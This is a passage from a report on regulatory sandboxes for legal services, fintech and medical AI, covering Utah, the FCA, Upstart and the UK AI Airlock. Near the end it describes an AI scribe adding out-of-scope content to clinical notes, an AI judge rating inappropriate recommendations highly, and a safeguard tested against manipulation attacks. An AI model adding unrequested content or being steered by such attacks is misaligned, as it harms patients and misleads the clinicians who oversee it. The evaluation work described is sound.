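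Complaint counts miss clients who do not know they received bad advice. For most of the first year and a half, the most common service was end-of-life planning, which includes wills. A mistake in a will may be discovered only after the client dies. At a hypothetical rate of one complaint per 100 harmed clients, nine complaints would mean about 900 harmed clients, or one for every 85 services.

The total also mixes ordinary legal work with the new kind. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement delivered about four-fifths of the services. Cornett and colleagues do not divide the complaints by type of provider. If all nine complaints came from the other roughly 14,000 services, the rate for those would be about one per 1,500 services. The only provider authorised to work with little or no involvement from a lawyer never opened for business, so the total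 includes no services delivered under the riskiest model.

It is also hard to say whether the rate is low. LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) reports a finding that the new providers in Utah and Arizona did not draw substantially more complaints than lawyers. But nobody systematically collects comparable data on traditional lawyers, and a complaint to a sandbox office is not the same as a disciplinary case or a malpractice suit.

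Critics said the regulator was too passive in relying on complaints to find harm. Jeffrey Eisenberg, a trial lawyer who represents consumers, pointed out in 2022 that the office had completed only three audits and had not disclosed how it conducted them. In March 2023, the court responded to concerns about relying on complaints by requiring providers to survey their clients. Surveys reach people who would never file a complaint, but a client who doesn't know their will is invalid may still report being satisfied.

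Independent lawyers could find such errors by reading a random sample of files. If they read 500 and found no serious mistakes, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.6%. But this takes staff, and the sandbox had two full-time employees most of the time.

### What became of Utah's scheme

The court narrowed the sandbox in 2023 and again in 2024 to providers that would reach people in Utah whom the legal market served poorly. Many of the earlier entrants were low-risk firms that took up a disproportionate share of the office's time. The office stopped publishing detailed monthly reports after January 2024 and removed the old ones from its website a year later. It now posts monthly figures again, but fewer of them. The sandbox now operates within the state bar and is authorised until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*.

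A court working group on legal technology reviewed the experience with the sandbox in an August 2026 draft report, included in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026). It concluded that a lack of data on harm reveals little. It advised other states to design their data collection with outside experts before opening a sandbox, and to hire more than two people.

By then, chatbots had made part of the experiment obsolete, because people were using them for legal advice and court documents though no provider had applied to the sandbox. The working group noted that the chatbots' errors were appearing in court. It proposed exempting legal software from the rules against unlicensed practice if the software carries clear warnings, and advised against keeping the sandbox open just to wait for AI that can work without a lawyer. If the court agrees, Utah will allow software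 to give legal advice on its own, although the seven-year trial never tested such a service.

### Counting harm without punishing honesty

Trials also need measures of success. The symptom line could avoid missing any heart attacks by telling every caller to see a doctor that day, but this would fill the clinics and make the line useless. A regulator cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking without some estimate of the benefit. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* estimates that the legal sandbox produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for each dollar invested in its first three years. That estimate is relevant to whether Utah should continue the sandbox, but it would hardly change if a few clients were ruined. Trials also need to count users and services so that regulators can work out how often harm occurs.

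Early counts of harm are so small that they can overstate or understate the true rate. When Utah's sandbox had delivered about 3,000 services, IAALS reported two harm-related complaints, or one in 1,500. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reported six by June 2022, or one in 3,892. The rate had halved again by 2024. The apparent improvement since the first count may be due to chance, because two complaints in 3,000 services are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400 to one in 12,000.

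Utah's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) records three complaints by September 2022 about clients who had failed to use their legal rights. With so few cases, the details are more useful than the rate. A regulator would want to know whether all three came from the same firm or involved the same missed deadline, since either would point to a fault that someone could fix.

Judging firms by the harm they report can also reward those that look least carefully. Suppose one firm makes ten serious errors and reports the eight it finds, while another makes twenty and reports the four it finds. A regulator that ranks firms by reported errors will prefer the second firm, which gives the first a reason to stop looking.

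Aviation partly avoids this problem. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and has no power to punish them. A sandbox authority could similarly promise not to penalise firms for errors they report promptly and correct. It could then check a random sample of cases itself and penalise firms only for serious errors they left out of their logs.

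## What have fintech sandboxes taught regulators?

After ten years of sandboxes for financial technology firms, or fintechs, there is plenty of evidence about how the firms fared but much less about their customers. Some of the best evidence on customers comes from people outside the sandboxes.

### How a firm passes through the British sandbox

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets five requirements for firms that want to enter the sandbox. The firm's product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new and be likely to benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to test with real customers and need the sandbox to do so. Its case is weaker if its business fits easily within existing rules or if it could answer its question without a live test.

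The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out what happens next:

1. The sandbox team checks the application within two or three weeks. Firms that it turns away get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.
2. A panel of senior FCA staff decides whether to admit the firm, usually within another 8 to 12 weeks.
3. The firm and its case officer spend about four weeks preparing the test. A firm without a licence applies for a restricted one.
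4. The test runs for about six months.
5. The firm sends the FCA a report on the results within three months. If it has a restricted licence and wants to carry on, it applies to have the restrictions lifted.

The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) explains that the restrictions on sandbox tests are legally binding and can limit the number or type of customers. Every firm also needs a plan to end its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

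Other safeguards depend on the product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a firm that promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value without interest. The firm had to hold extra capital in case the sales fell through. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money was lost. Another firm sent customers automated financial advice straight away, but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that an adviser had checked it.

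These safeguards also affect what a test can reveal. The adviser's checks give the firm a list of the algorithm's mistakes to study. Under a refund guarantee, the firm bears customers' losses, so customers may have nothing to complain about. The regulator would have to count the refunds to learn how often money went missing.

From 2016 to the end of 2023, the FCA accepted 172 of 629 applications to its sandbox, or 27%. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142, or 10%, according to the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the most common reasons for refusal that year were that firms had not shown they needed the support (59% of rejected firms) and that they were not innovative enough (58%).

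Many firms accepted into a sandbox never run a test. In a review of its first ten years of innovation services, the FCA reports that only 44% of accepted firms in wholesale finance, which serve other businesses, tested their product. Among firms that wanted to issue shares in investment funds as digital tokens, 25% did. The number of live tests that could have revealed failures is therefore well below the number of firms admitted.

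### What the FCA counted

The FCA's 2017 report covers the first two groups of firms. Of the 50 firms accepted, 41 had tested or were testing by then. The FCA cited signs of success, including that 75% of the first group had completed their tests, about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after the test. About a third had substantially changed their business model before launch.

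On consumer protection, the FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards and that it had designed extra ones with the firms. It also said one firm had successfully used its exit plan when too few customers wanted its product. The report describes these precautions but does not count the customers who lost money, the refunds or the mistakes that a safeguard caught in time.

The tests of automated advice came closest to producing safety lessons. In one, an experienced adviser sat with the customer and could correct a recommendation before the customer received it. The firm could then amend its algorithm. This could meet all four conditions for a safety lesson, but the FCA does not report how many recommendations the advisers changed, or whether the original versions would have harmed anyone.

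The tests of digital currencies were more informative. Firms found that transfer times were unpredictable and that the currency's value could swing, although the swings were already clear to anyone who had followed the price of bitcoin. The FCA says testing on a small scale helped firms improve how they managed such risks before a full launch.

The FCA also learned that banks were refusing accounts to whole categories of sandbox firms, some of which then could not run their tests as planned. This lesson was about competition, and it would have been hard to learn by reviewing documents.

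One early test did measure what happened to customers. HSBC and the start-up Pariti tried an app with automated rules to help people save, and the FCA's behavioural economists helped them prepare. The FCA reports that users saved about 20% more than similar people outside the trial. A comparison like this could also have counted missed bills or overdraft fees among the people the app had encouraged to save. The FCA could therefore build measures of harm into at least some sandbox tests without a new method.

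In its 2019 evaluation, the FCA compared firms that had tested in the sandbox's first group with applicants it had rejected. About two years later, 76% of the sandbox firms and 57% of the rejected applicants were still active in the United Kingdom. With only 24 sandbox firms and about 45 rejected applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The FCA had also picked well-prepared firms, which might have lasted longer anyway. It acknowledged that it could not isolate the effect of its support. It also concluded that it did not have enough evidence to claim that its support led firms to treat customers more fairly.

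Later publications have much the same gap. A case study in the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, which covers 2025, describes how the firm Count Finance tested the accuracy and reliability of fully automated financial advice, but it gives no error rate. The FCA plans to be clearer about what it wants to see in tests and to put more firms with similar products through the sandbox at the same time, which would make their results easier to compare. It has begun with stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a steady value.

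### Capital, survival and patents

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known independent evidence. The FCA admitted early firms to its sandbox in groups at different dates, and the economists used these differences in timing to separate the sandbox's effect from general trends. For instance, if investors became keener on all fintechs in 2018, firms that had not yet entered the sandbox would benefit too, so the change would not count as an effect of entry.

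They found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%. The second figure is a relative increase, so a firm with a 10% chance of raising money in a given period would have a 15% chance after entering. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

The working-paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), gives some clues about the reasons. Smaller and younger firms benefited most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who would know least about a British start-up. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules. But Allen notes that the economists did not rule out another explanation, that investors treated admission as an endorsement.

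Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, used different comparisons and did not find the same gain. They matched each sandbox firm with another fast-growing start-up founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox firms averaged about 22 employees, compared with 11 for the others, and were more likely to raise money in any given quarter (17% against 13%). But the sandbox firms did not do significantly better after entering than before. On this evidence, the FCA mostly picked firms that were already strong.

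The two results are hard to reconcile, though Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how each study adjusted for the firms' characteristics. Their fundraising comparison included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The safer conclusion is that sandbox firms attract more money than similar firms, but how much of the extra money is due to the sandbox is uncertain.

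Neither study was designed to measure harm to consumers, and the outcomes they did measure are poor substitutes. Suppose a sandbox firm lends to people who cannot afford to repay. In its first year, it makes more loans, collects fees and impresses investors. It survives and patents its scoring method. The firm has done well on all the measures that Cornelli and colleagues used, even though its borrowers may be in serious trouble.

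Suppose the test works as a safety trial should. The case officer notices that borrowers are falling behind on repayments, and the firm withdraws the product and closes. It raises no more capital, files no patents and counts as a failure in the survival figures. Its closure also lowers the FCA's count of firms heading for a wider launch. A sandbox that stopped dangerous products could therefore look worse on these measures than one that stopped none.

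According to Allen, Cornelli and colleagues wrote that their results do not necessarily mean that sandboxes make society better off, because helping firms raise capital is only one objective. The FCA nevertheless lists the funding figures among the key statistics in its ten-year review.

### Products that spread beyond the sandbox

Hellmann and colleagues found stronger evidence that the sandbox helped firms outside it. When a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's start-ups raised money a year later. The link was significant at only some of the time lags they tested, so the size and timing of the effect are uncertain.

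They suggest that firms copy one another's solutions to regulatory problems. Their example is Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy small stakes in start-ups. The platform and the FCA agreed that investors could certify themselves as suitable by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone later planning a similar platform knew the FCA would probably accept the same arrangement.

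Hellmann and colleagues count such imitation as a benefit because it increases competition. It also means that a method can reach far more people than the firm that tested it. A firm may leave the sandbox with a few hundred customers and grow slowly, while ten competitors adopt its method and reach a million people. If the quizzes fail to stop people from investing money they cannot afford to lose, the competitors will copy that flaw as well. Large companies copy too. After a start-up called Blink tested flight insurance with automated claims, established insurers launched similar products, although the FCA could not show that the test was the reason.

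A safety lesson from the first firm would therefore be more useful than the firm's small customer base suggests. But the competitors could use it only if they heard about it, and the FCA keeps the details of proposals confidential unless the firm agrees to share them or the law requires disclosure.

### Firms that never apply

Allen argues that regulators get a distorted picture of an industry from its sandbox. Some firms design their products to comply with existing law and have no need to apply. Others claim that the law does not cover them. Regulators then choose among the firms that apply, often without clear criteria.

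The FCA's entry rules support much of this argument, although the FCA does publish its criteria. It rejects firms that fit easily within existing regulations, so it learns little about conventional products from the sandbox. It also rejects firms with inadequate safeguards, which adds to the positive selection.

The most serious omission from sandboxes may be firms that deny the law applies to them. The Canadian crypto exchange QuadrigaCX held that it did not deal in securities and did not register with any securities regulator. It collapsed in 2019 owing about 76,000 clients at least 169 million Canadian dollars. The Ontario Securities Commission later concluded that most of the losses came from fraud by its founder, who had traded against his own clients with invented money. No sandbox would have revealed the fraud unless the founder had agreed to let a regulator inspect his accounts.

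Allen worries that regulators may grow too close to the firms they choose and become their "cheerleaders", a term she takes from Ahern. A regulator that has spent months helping a firm is embarrassed if the firm fails. Many fintech products are technically complicated, and officials who do not understand them well may have to rely on the firm's own account of the risks.

Defenders of sandboxes reply that regulators can encourage new products and still protect consumers. *The Sandbox Paradox* (Knight and Mitchell, 2020) summarises this argument alongside the objections. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, argues that a controlled setting lets regulators identify and reduce risks before a product spreads.

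The British record gives some support to both sides. The FCA has rejected most applicants and imposed costly conditions on some of those it accepted, which an uncritical supporter would be unlikely to do. It also tells firms not to apply if they mainly want an endorsement. But the signs of success it has published are mostly successes for the participating firms, although it supposedly set up the sandbox to benefit consumers.

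None of this shows that the FCA was lenient with a sandbox firm that was hurting people. Researchers could test for leniency by comparing how the FCA treated former participants and other firms that broke the same rules. Until then, Allen's warning about cheerleading plausibly describes the incentives, but it has less direct evidence behind it than her point about who applies.

### Canada's crypto platforms

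Canada's securities regulators relied heavily on sandboxes to work out how to regulate crypto trading platforms, where people buy digital currencies and often leave them for safekeeping. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines what they learned. The regulators reduced the most serious danger, that a platform's managers would steal or lose their clients' assets, as happened at QuadrigaCX and at FTX, the much larger exchange that failed in 2022.

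However, Sarro found that the regulators rarely anticipated new risks. They tended to act when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or when it had already hurt consumers badly enough to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction. Theft of client assets is a very old problem in finance, and QuadrigaCX had made it notorious in Canada. The regulators were right to require safe custody, but this case fails the exposure condition because they did not need a trial to discover the danger.

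The Canadian sandbox also lacked a clear end. Regulators oversaw platforms by exempting each one from particular rules on particular terms, and they kept doing so long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating this way. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. Regulators also tolerated stablecoin trading in 2023 and 2024, although their public statements had suggested that the terms did not allow it.

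If a trial has no end date, nobody has to decide whether it has gone well enough to extend. A platform can gain hundreds of thousands of customers while its exemption is still officially temporary. Sarro suggests that sandbox designers consider when regulators should have to replace individual exemptions with general rules. Regulators could also use that deadline to review what had gone wrong so far.

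### Questions that need no live test

In 2019, the United Nations Secretary-General's Special Advocate for Inclusive Finance for Development and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published a review of early sandboxes. They concluded that regulators could resolve most of the regulatory questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. An innovation office, where staff advise firms on how the rules apply, could often achieve similar results for less money. Allen reports that almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the review had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take.

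The finding is about regulatory questions, like the one CNIL worked on with France Travail. Live tests can still help with safety, because only tests with real users can show whether customers will misread automated advice, or how many will ignore an instruction to wait for the second message.

But if most sandbox tests were for questions that could be answered without customers, their designers probably had little reason to look for failures that would appear only with customers. The FCA now counts it against applicants if they do not need a live test. This should leave more room for tests that could produce safety lessons, if the firms and their case officers plan to look for them.

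### Upstart's no-action letter

The United States Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used no-action letters, which resemble the FCA's promises not to take enforcement action against sandbox firms over a test. It issued the first in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Upstart's model considered applicants' education and employment as well as the usual credit history.

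The letter concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The worry was that education might partly stand in for race, since American colleges differ greatly in racial make-up. Upstart agreed to test its model for such effects and report the results to the Bureau.

The Bureau published some of these results, which Upstart had calculated itself, in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a more traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose in every racial and ethnic group tested. The Bureau also said the results showed no disparities that called for further analysis under the agreed plan.

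These results suggest a real benefit, but a regulator who looks only at each group's improvement over a traditional model can miss a widening gap between groups. In a hypothetical example, a traditional lender approves 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. A new model approves a fifth more in each group, or 60 and 36. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 20 to 24 percentage points.

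An outside advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, was the first to raise concerns publicly. In February 2020, it reported the results of requesting loan offers from Upstart for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method, and a handful of invented applicants cannot show how the model treats borrowers on average. Still, anyone with access to the website could have run the same test at little expense.

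Upstart later changed how its model treated colleges that mainly serve minority students. In December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax independently monitor its lending. The firm reported in November 2021 that Black applicants were approved at substantially lower rates than white applicants. By then Upstart's model was in wide use, with more than a million loans that year.

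A gap in approvals does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because applicants' finances also differ between groups. The legal question depends largely on whether the lender could use another model that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap. The monitor found a candidate, but wrote in its final report in March 2024 that it and Upstart could not agree on whether that model was accurate enough.

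The Bureau had given Upstart a second letter in November 2020. Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, but under the letter the Bureau needed time to review such changes first. The company chose to give up the letter's protection so it could keep updating its model, and the letter ended at its request in June 2022. A few months later, the Bureau abandoned its policy on no-action letters, having concluded that the policy had not achieved its aims.

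The letter gave the Bureau data it would not otherwise have had. However, the monitor, whose work an advocacy group had prompted, found the disparity in approvals four years after the first letter. The record was public and detailed, but it came after the model's use had expanded. The Bureau could have commissioned a similar examination in 2017, when the model was making far fewer decisions.

### China's peer-to-peer lenders

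Chinese peer-to-peer lending shows what can happen when a financial product spreads without a trial. The platforms matched savers with people or small businesses that wanted to borrow. The first opened in Shanghai in 2007. The central government did not test the idea in a few cities first, as it did with many policies, and for years no regulator had clear responsibility for it. Ministries issued joint guidelines in July 2015 and detailed rules in August 2016. The banking regulator later estimated that about 5,000 platforms operated at the peak.

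Some platforms were plainly fraudulent. Ezubao took more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 investors before the police closed it in December 2015, and one of its executives said that 95% of its advertised projects were fake. Others promised fixed returns that they could not guarantee, or pooled investors' money instead of matching each loan. The 2016 rules banned both practices. Many platforms then failed in the summer of 2018, and by November 2020 the regulator reported that none were left. A few months earlier, its chairman had said that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan.

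A sandbox would probably have caught only some of this. Ezubao's owners would not have applied, or would have shown the regulator a few genuine loans. In the panic of 2018, investors who saw one platform collapse tried to withdraw from others. That was a failure of scale, which ten small platforms under supervision would not have reproduced.

A trial might have revealed the promises of fixed returns, since ordinary platforms used them to attract customers, but regulators could also have learned about them by reading the advertisements. Above all, China lacked a rule requiring platforms to get permission to operate. Without one, even a very good sandbox would have covered only the platforms that volunteered.

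### The Chinese central bank's sandbox

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, announced its own fintech trial in Beijing in December 2019 and named the first six projects the following month. They included small-business loans, software that turned a phone into a card terminal, and a system that tracked goods with connected sensors. In April 2020 the bank extended the trial to Shanghai, Shenzhen and several other places.

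The participants were very different from the peer-to-peer platforms. Large state-owned banks such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China led many of the projects, and technology companies generally took part as their partners. This caution is understandable after the losses of the previous five years. But it meant the central bank was observing organisations with experienced compliance staff, and it could learn little from their mistakes about how an aggressive newcomer would behave.

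The Chinese scheme was more open than the British one before a test began. The central bank published a declaration in which the participants described the service, its possible risks, their precautions and how customers could complain or get compensation. The public could comment, so outsiders could point out a danger before anyone was exposed to it. British customers cannot do this if they do not know the details of a proposal.

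A declaration written before a test cannot record what went wrong during it. British firms send the FCA a written report of their results, but in confidence. If a regulator published both the declaration and the report, readers could check whether the predicted risks had materialised and whether customers had run into others.

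## What have AI sandboxes found so far?

AI sandboxes are newer than fintech sandboxes and have handled fewer products, but some publish far more detail about their tests. Others have not tested any products. The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Applied and entered | Live test? | Failures published | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025–26 | 44 applied, 12 systems entered, 11 finished | No | None in the government's closing account | Compliance guides |
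| Germany, 2025 | Two firms agreed to take part | No | None, as neither product was ready to test | Advice on choosing participants |
| UK AI Airlock pilot, 2024–25 | About 40 applied, 5 entered, 4 finished | No, though doctors and hospital staff took part | Unanswered questions, unreliable automated marking, possible over-reliance on AI | Changes to two products, and recommendations |
| UK AI Airlock Phase 2, 2025–26 | 51 applied, 7 entered | Partly, with one product on real consultations | Notes that went beyond the product's purpose, and a safeguard that made no difference | Recommendations |
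| Singapore's assurance pilot, 2025 | 17 organisations, paired with 16 testers | Varied, but on working applications | Mostly weaknesses in testing methods | Testing guidance |
| Hong Kong's sandbox for banks, first group | Over 40 proposals, 15 accepted from 10 banks | Mainly controlled trials | General problems, such as invented facts | Advice to banks |
| UK AI Live Testing, first group | A small group of financial firms | Yes | None at the launch | Nothing yet at the launch |
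| Norway's privacy sandbox, first round | 25 applied, 4 entered | Mostly legal analysis | Mainly legal obstacles | Legal guidance |
| China's experiment bases, 2021 | 92 bases chosen | Yes, in public services | No public national list | Unclear |

### A sandbox in every EU country

Every EU member state must have a sandbox, but the amended text of the law, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, makes live testing optional. The firm and the authority agree on a plan to develop and test the product for a limited time, and the plan can involve only documents and stored data.

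An authority that suspends a test because of a danger must tell the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Authorities must also publish a yearly report, or a summary of it, covering incidents and lessons. The first is due a year after a sandbox is established, so a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day has until August 2028 to report.

The amendments that set the 2 August 2027 deadline took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. The law firm CMS notes that the AI Office may now set up its own EU-level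 sandbox.

The Commission also has to write common rules for the sandboxes. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, these must cover who can enter, how firms apply and leave, and who supervises them. Entry must normally be free for small firms, and applicants must get an answer within three months. The rules must also ensure that sandboxes help develop tools for measuring qualities such as accuracy and robustness, which is the closest Article 58 comes to requiring safety tests.

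The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on a draft of these rules in March 2026. The Commission had still not adopted any at the start of April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The research service also warns that some countries will give their sandboxes more money and staff than others, and that firms may choose the less strict ones. Article 58 could make this more tempting, because every member state must give sandbox participation the same legal effect, wherever it took place.

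### Spain and Germany tested compliance

Spain started its sandbox before the deadline, admitting 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025. Eleven of them received diplomas at a closing ceremony in June 2026. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service describes three phases in *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Firms first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked whether the systems complied with the AI Act.

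The Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA, calls the sandbox "a theoretical testing environment". Its main product was a set of guides that help other companies meet the requirements for high-risk systems. This kind of work could still uncover a danger if, for example, a firm had to document how a person can overrule its system and discovered that nobody could do so in time. But the ministry reports no such discovery in its closing account and does not explain why one system dropped out. The withdrawal would be much more informative if the system could not meet the rules than if its owner ran out of money.

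Germany ran a smaller pilot in 2025, described in the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*. The agency, which regulates Germany's telecoms and energy networks, simulated an AI Act sandbox with two partner authorities and two medical-device firms. Both products were at an early stage, and neither firm had test data it could lawfully use, so no technical testing took place. The participants worked mainly on how the AI Act overlaps with European law on medical devices and personal data.

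The pilot taught the authorities to check that a firm has usable data before admitting it. They also want future participants to bring software that works well enough to test but is still open to change. This would make safety lessons more likely, since a finished product is expensive to alter and an early design has little to test.

### How Britain's AI Airlock works

The most informative AI sandbox so far is the AI Airlock, which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened in 2024 for AI with a medical purpose. About 40 developers applied to the pilot in two weeks that autumn. The agency shortlisted nine and admitted five, one of which became insolvent. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the other four cases in enough detail for outsiders to find weaknesses in them.

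The Airlock used three kinds of test. In simulations, experts discussed a product in a workshop. In virtual tests, a firm ran its software on stored or artificial data. In real-world tests, people tried the product in the kind of setting it was meant for, but nobody used its output to treat patients. Even the real-world tests were therefore less risky than Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, but also less able to show what happens when someone acts on a wrong output.

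Because the tests had to finish by March 2025, the MHRA wanted products ready to try, from firms with their own data and a place to run the software. This is another form of positive selection. It helped the Airlock avoid Germany's problem, but it favoured the firms already best prepared to test their own products.

### False answers and missing answers

Language models sometimes state false things fluently, which is called hallucination. The British start-up AutoMedica tried to reduce it in SmartGuideline, a tool that answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. The tool looks up relevant passages in official guidance and bases its answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or OpenAI's GPT-4o without knowing which they were using. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 23 of GPT-4o's 436 answers and in none of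 SmartGuideline's 436.

The difference is large enough to show that the method helps. But by the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true rate of false answers could still be as high as 0.7%. If a hospital's doctors asked it 1,000 questions a week, that would mean about seven a week.

An earlier version of SmartGuideline had a different fault. It failed to answer 35 of 413 test questions (8.5%), though it gave no false answers. Strict safety rules had made it sensitive to wording, and it lacked information about drugs, which many of the questions were about. AutoMedica added drug data, and the later version left only five of 436 questions unanswered. That version could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but it gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

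The case study treats an unanswered question as carrying no clinical risk, because the doctor receives no information to act on. That seems too generous, since a doctor who gets no answer during a busy clinic may guess instead of opening the full guideline. The test did not measure what doctors did next.

### When an AI marks another AI

Philips, the medical technology company, is developing a tool that writes the summary at the end of a radiology report. Testing it requires many reports, including some on rare conditions, so Philips experimented with artificial ones. A language model wrote 4,000, modelled on real reports from an American hospital. A language model then summarised the findings, and another scored the summaries for accuracy, clarity, completeness and whether the report supported them.

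Two radiologists checked the automated judge's marks for 70 summaries. In 140 verdicts on each measure, they disagreed with the judge 35 times on accuracy and 49 times on completeness. The judge tended to give high marks, especially to summaries that contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones. The radiologists objected, for example, to recommendations for surgery, which radiologists would not normally make. A developer who used this judge to choose between two versions of the tool could pick the one that makes more inappropriate recommendations.

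The radiologists were also an imperfect standard. When they rated how closely 20 artificial reports resembled the originals, their scores showed almost no reliable agreement. The MHRA suggests that the sample was too small or that the radiologists had too little training in scoring.

There was no time to assess whether the tool's summaries were clinically correct, which was the most important question for patients. According to the MHRA, the language model had also been trained on the hospital reports, so the test could not show how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

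### Explanations that doctors like

OncoFlow, another British company, makes software for the teams of specialists who plan cancer treatment. The software extracts facts from a patient's reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. The company wanted to know whether a simpler program, whose reasoning is easier to explain, could do this as well as a language model. On about 12,000 reports from breast cancer patients in London, the simpler program did badly, while the best language model was up to 90% accurate.

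OncoFlow therefore kept the language model and tried to explain its output, for example by showing which details had most influenced a recommendation. It surveyed 16 clinicians, and three-quarters said that understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important. The survey shows that clinicians want explanations, but not that explanations help them catch mistakes. OncoFlow could have tested that by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the clinicians noticed with and without an explanation.

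The tests found some faults. The software could produce unclear output when records conflicted, for instance when a scan suggested that a cancer had spread but the pathology report did not confirm it. It also risked making confident but unsupported suggestions where guidelines were limited, as with rare tumours. OncoFlow responded by flagging uncertain output for a person to review. How much this helps depends on how well the software detects uncertainty, and it might not flag confident mistakes.

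### Readers who increasingly agreed with the AI

The pilot's most interesting finding came from Newton's Tree, a company whose dashboard monitors AI products after hospitals install them. The dashboard tracks the quality of incoming images, changes in the AI's output, and how often staff agree with it. Growing agreement can be a warning sign, because staff may have stopped checking the output.

Newton's Tree had four people in Leeds and four in Glasgow read chest X-rays with AI suggestions. The mix of normal and abnormal X-rays was the same at both sites. Readers' agreement with the AI stayed roughly level in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning.

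The MHRA interprets the Glasgow result as a sign of over-reliance, and suggests that tiredness and inexperience may have contributed. That is plausible, but the analysis was unfinished, and with only four readers at each site, one person could have produced the trend. The trainees may also have learned when the AI was right. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether readers increasingly agreed with the AI on the cases it got wrong.

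Even so, a trial in Leeds alone would have revealed nothing to investigate. The test also raised a question that the Airlock's workshops could not settle, which is whether the hospital or the manufacturer has to act when a dashboard shows that staff may be relying too much on an AI.

### A scribe that did more than take notes

Phase 2 of the Airlock began in April 2025 and admitted seven products from 51 applicants. Four of the seven took part only in workshops. The most revealing of the other three was TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It counts as a low-risk documentation tool, and British rules let manufacturers certify such tools themselves. The question was whether it sometimes goes beyond documentation, for example by adding a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. A product meant to do that might belong in a higher risk class.

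The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) states that tests detected possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of notes from real consultations when no safeguards were used, and in 20% when they were. The company's own account, in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), gives a fall from 2.9% to 1.3%, but it counts short pieces of text instead of whole notes.

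The two sets of figures are compatible. If every note had 17 pieces and the errors were independent, errors in 2.9% of pieces would affect 39% of notes, and errors in 1.3% would affect 20%. Doctors sign whole notes, so the per-note figures are the relevant ones for deciding how carefully to check them.

The tests compared how TORTUS's two safeguards performed on artificial data and in real use. One blocks instructions that would push the software beyond its task. It worked well against the deliberate attacks in the virtual test but had no significant effect on real notes, because real users rarely try to manipulate the software. It may still be worth keeping for the rare user who does.

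The other safeguard looks for hallucinated content and removes it. In the virtual test it cut the share of out-of-scope text from 2.2% to 0.3%, a reduction of 86%, but in real use the reduction was 55%. The MHRA calls this safeguard consistently effective, and it did help in both settings, but the virtual test made it look considerably better than it was. More than four times as much out-of-scope text remained in real use as the test had suggested.

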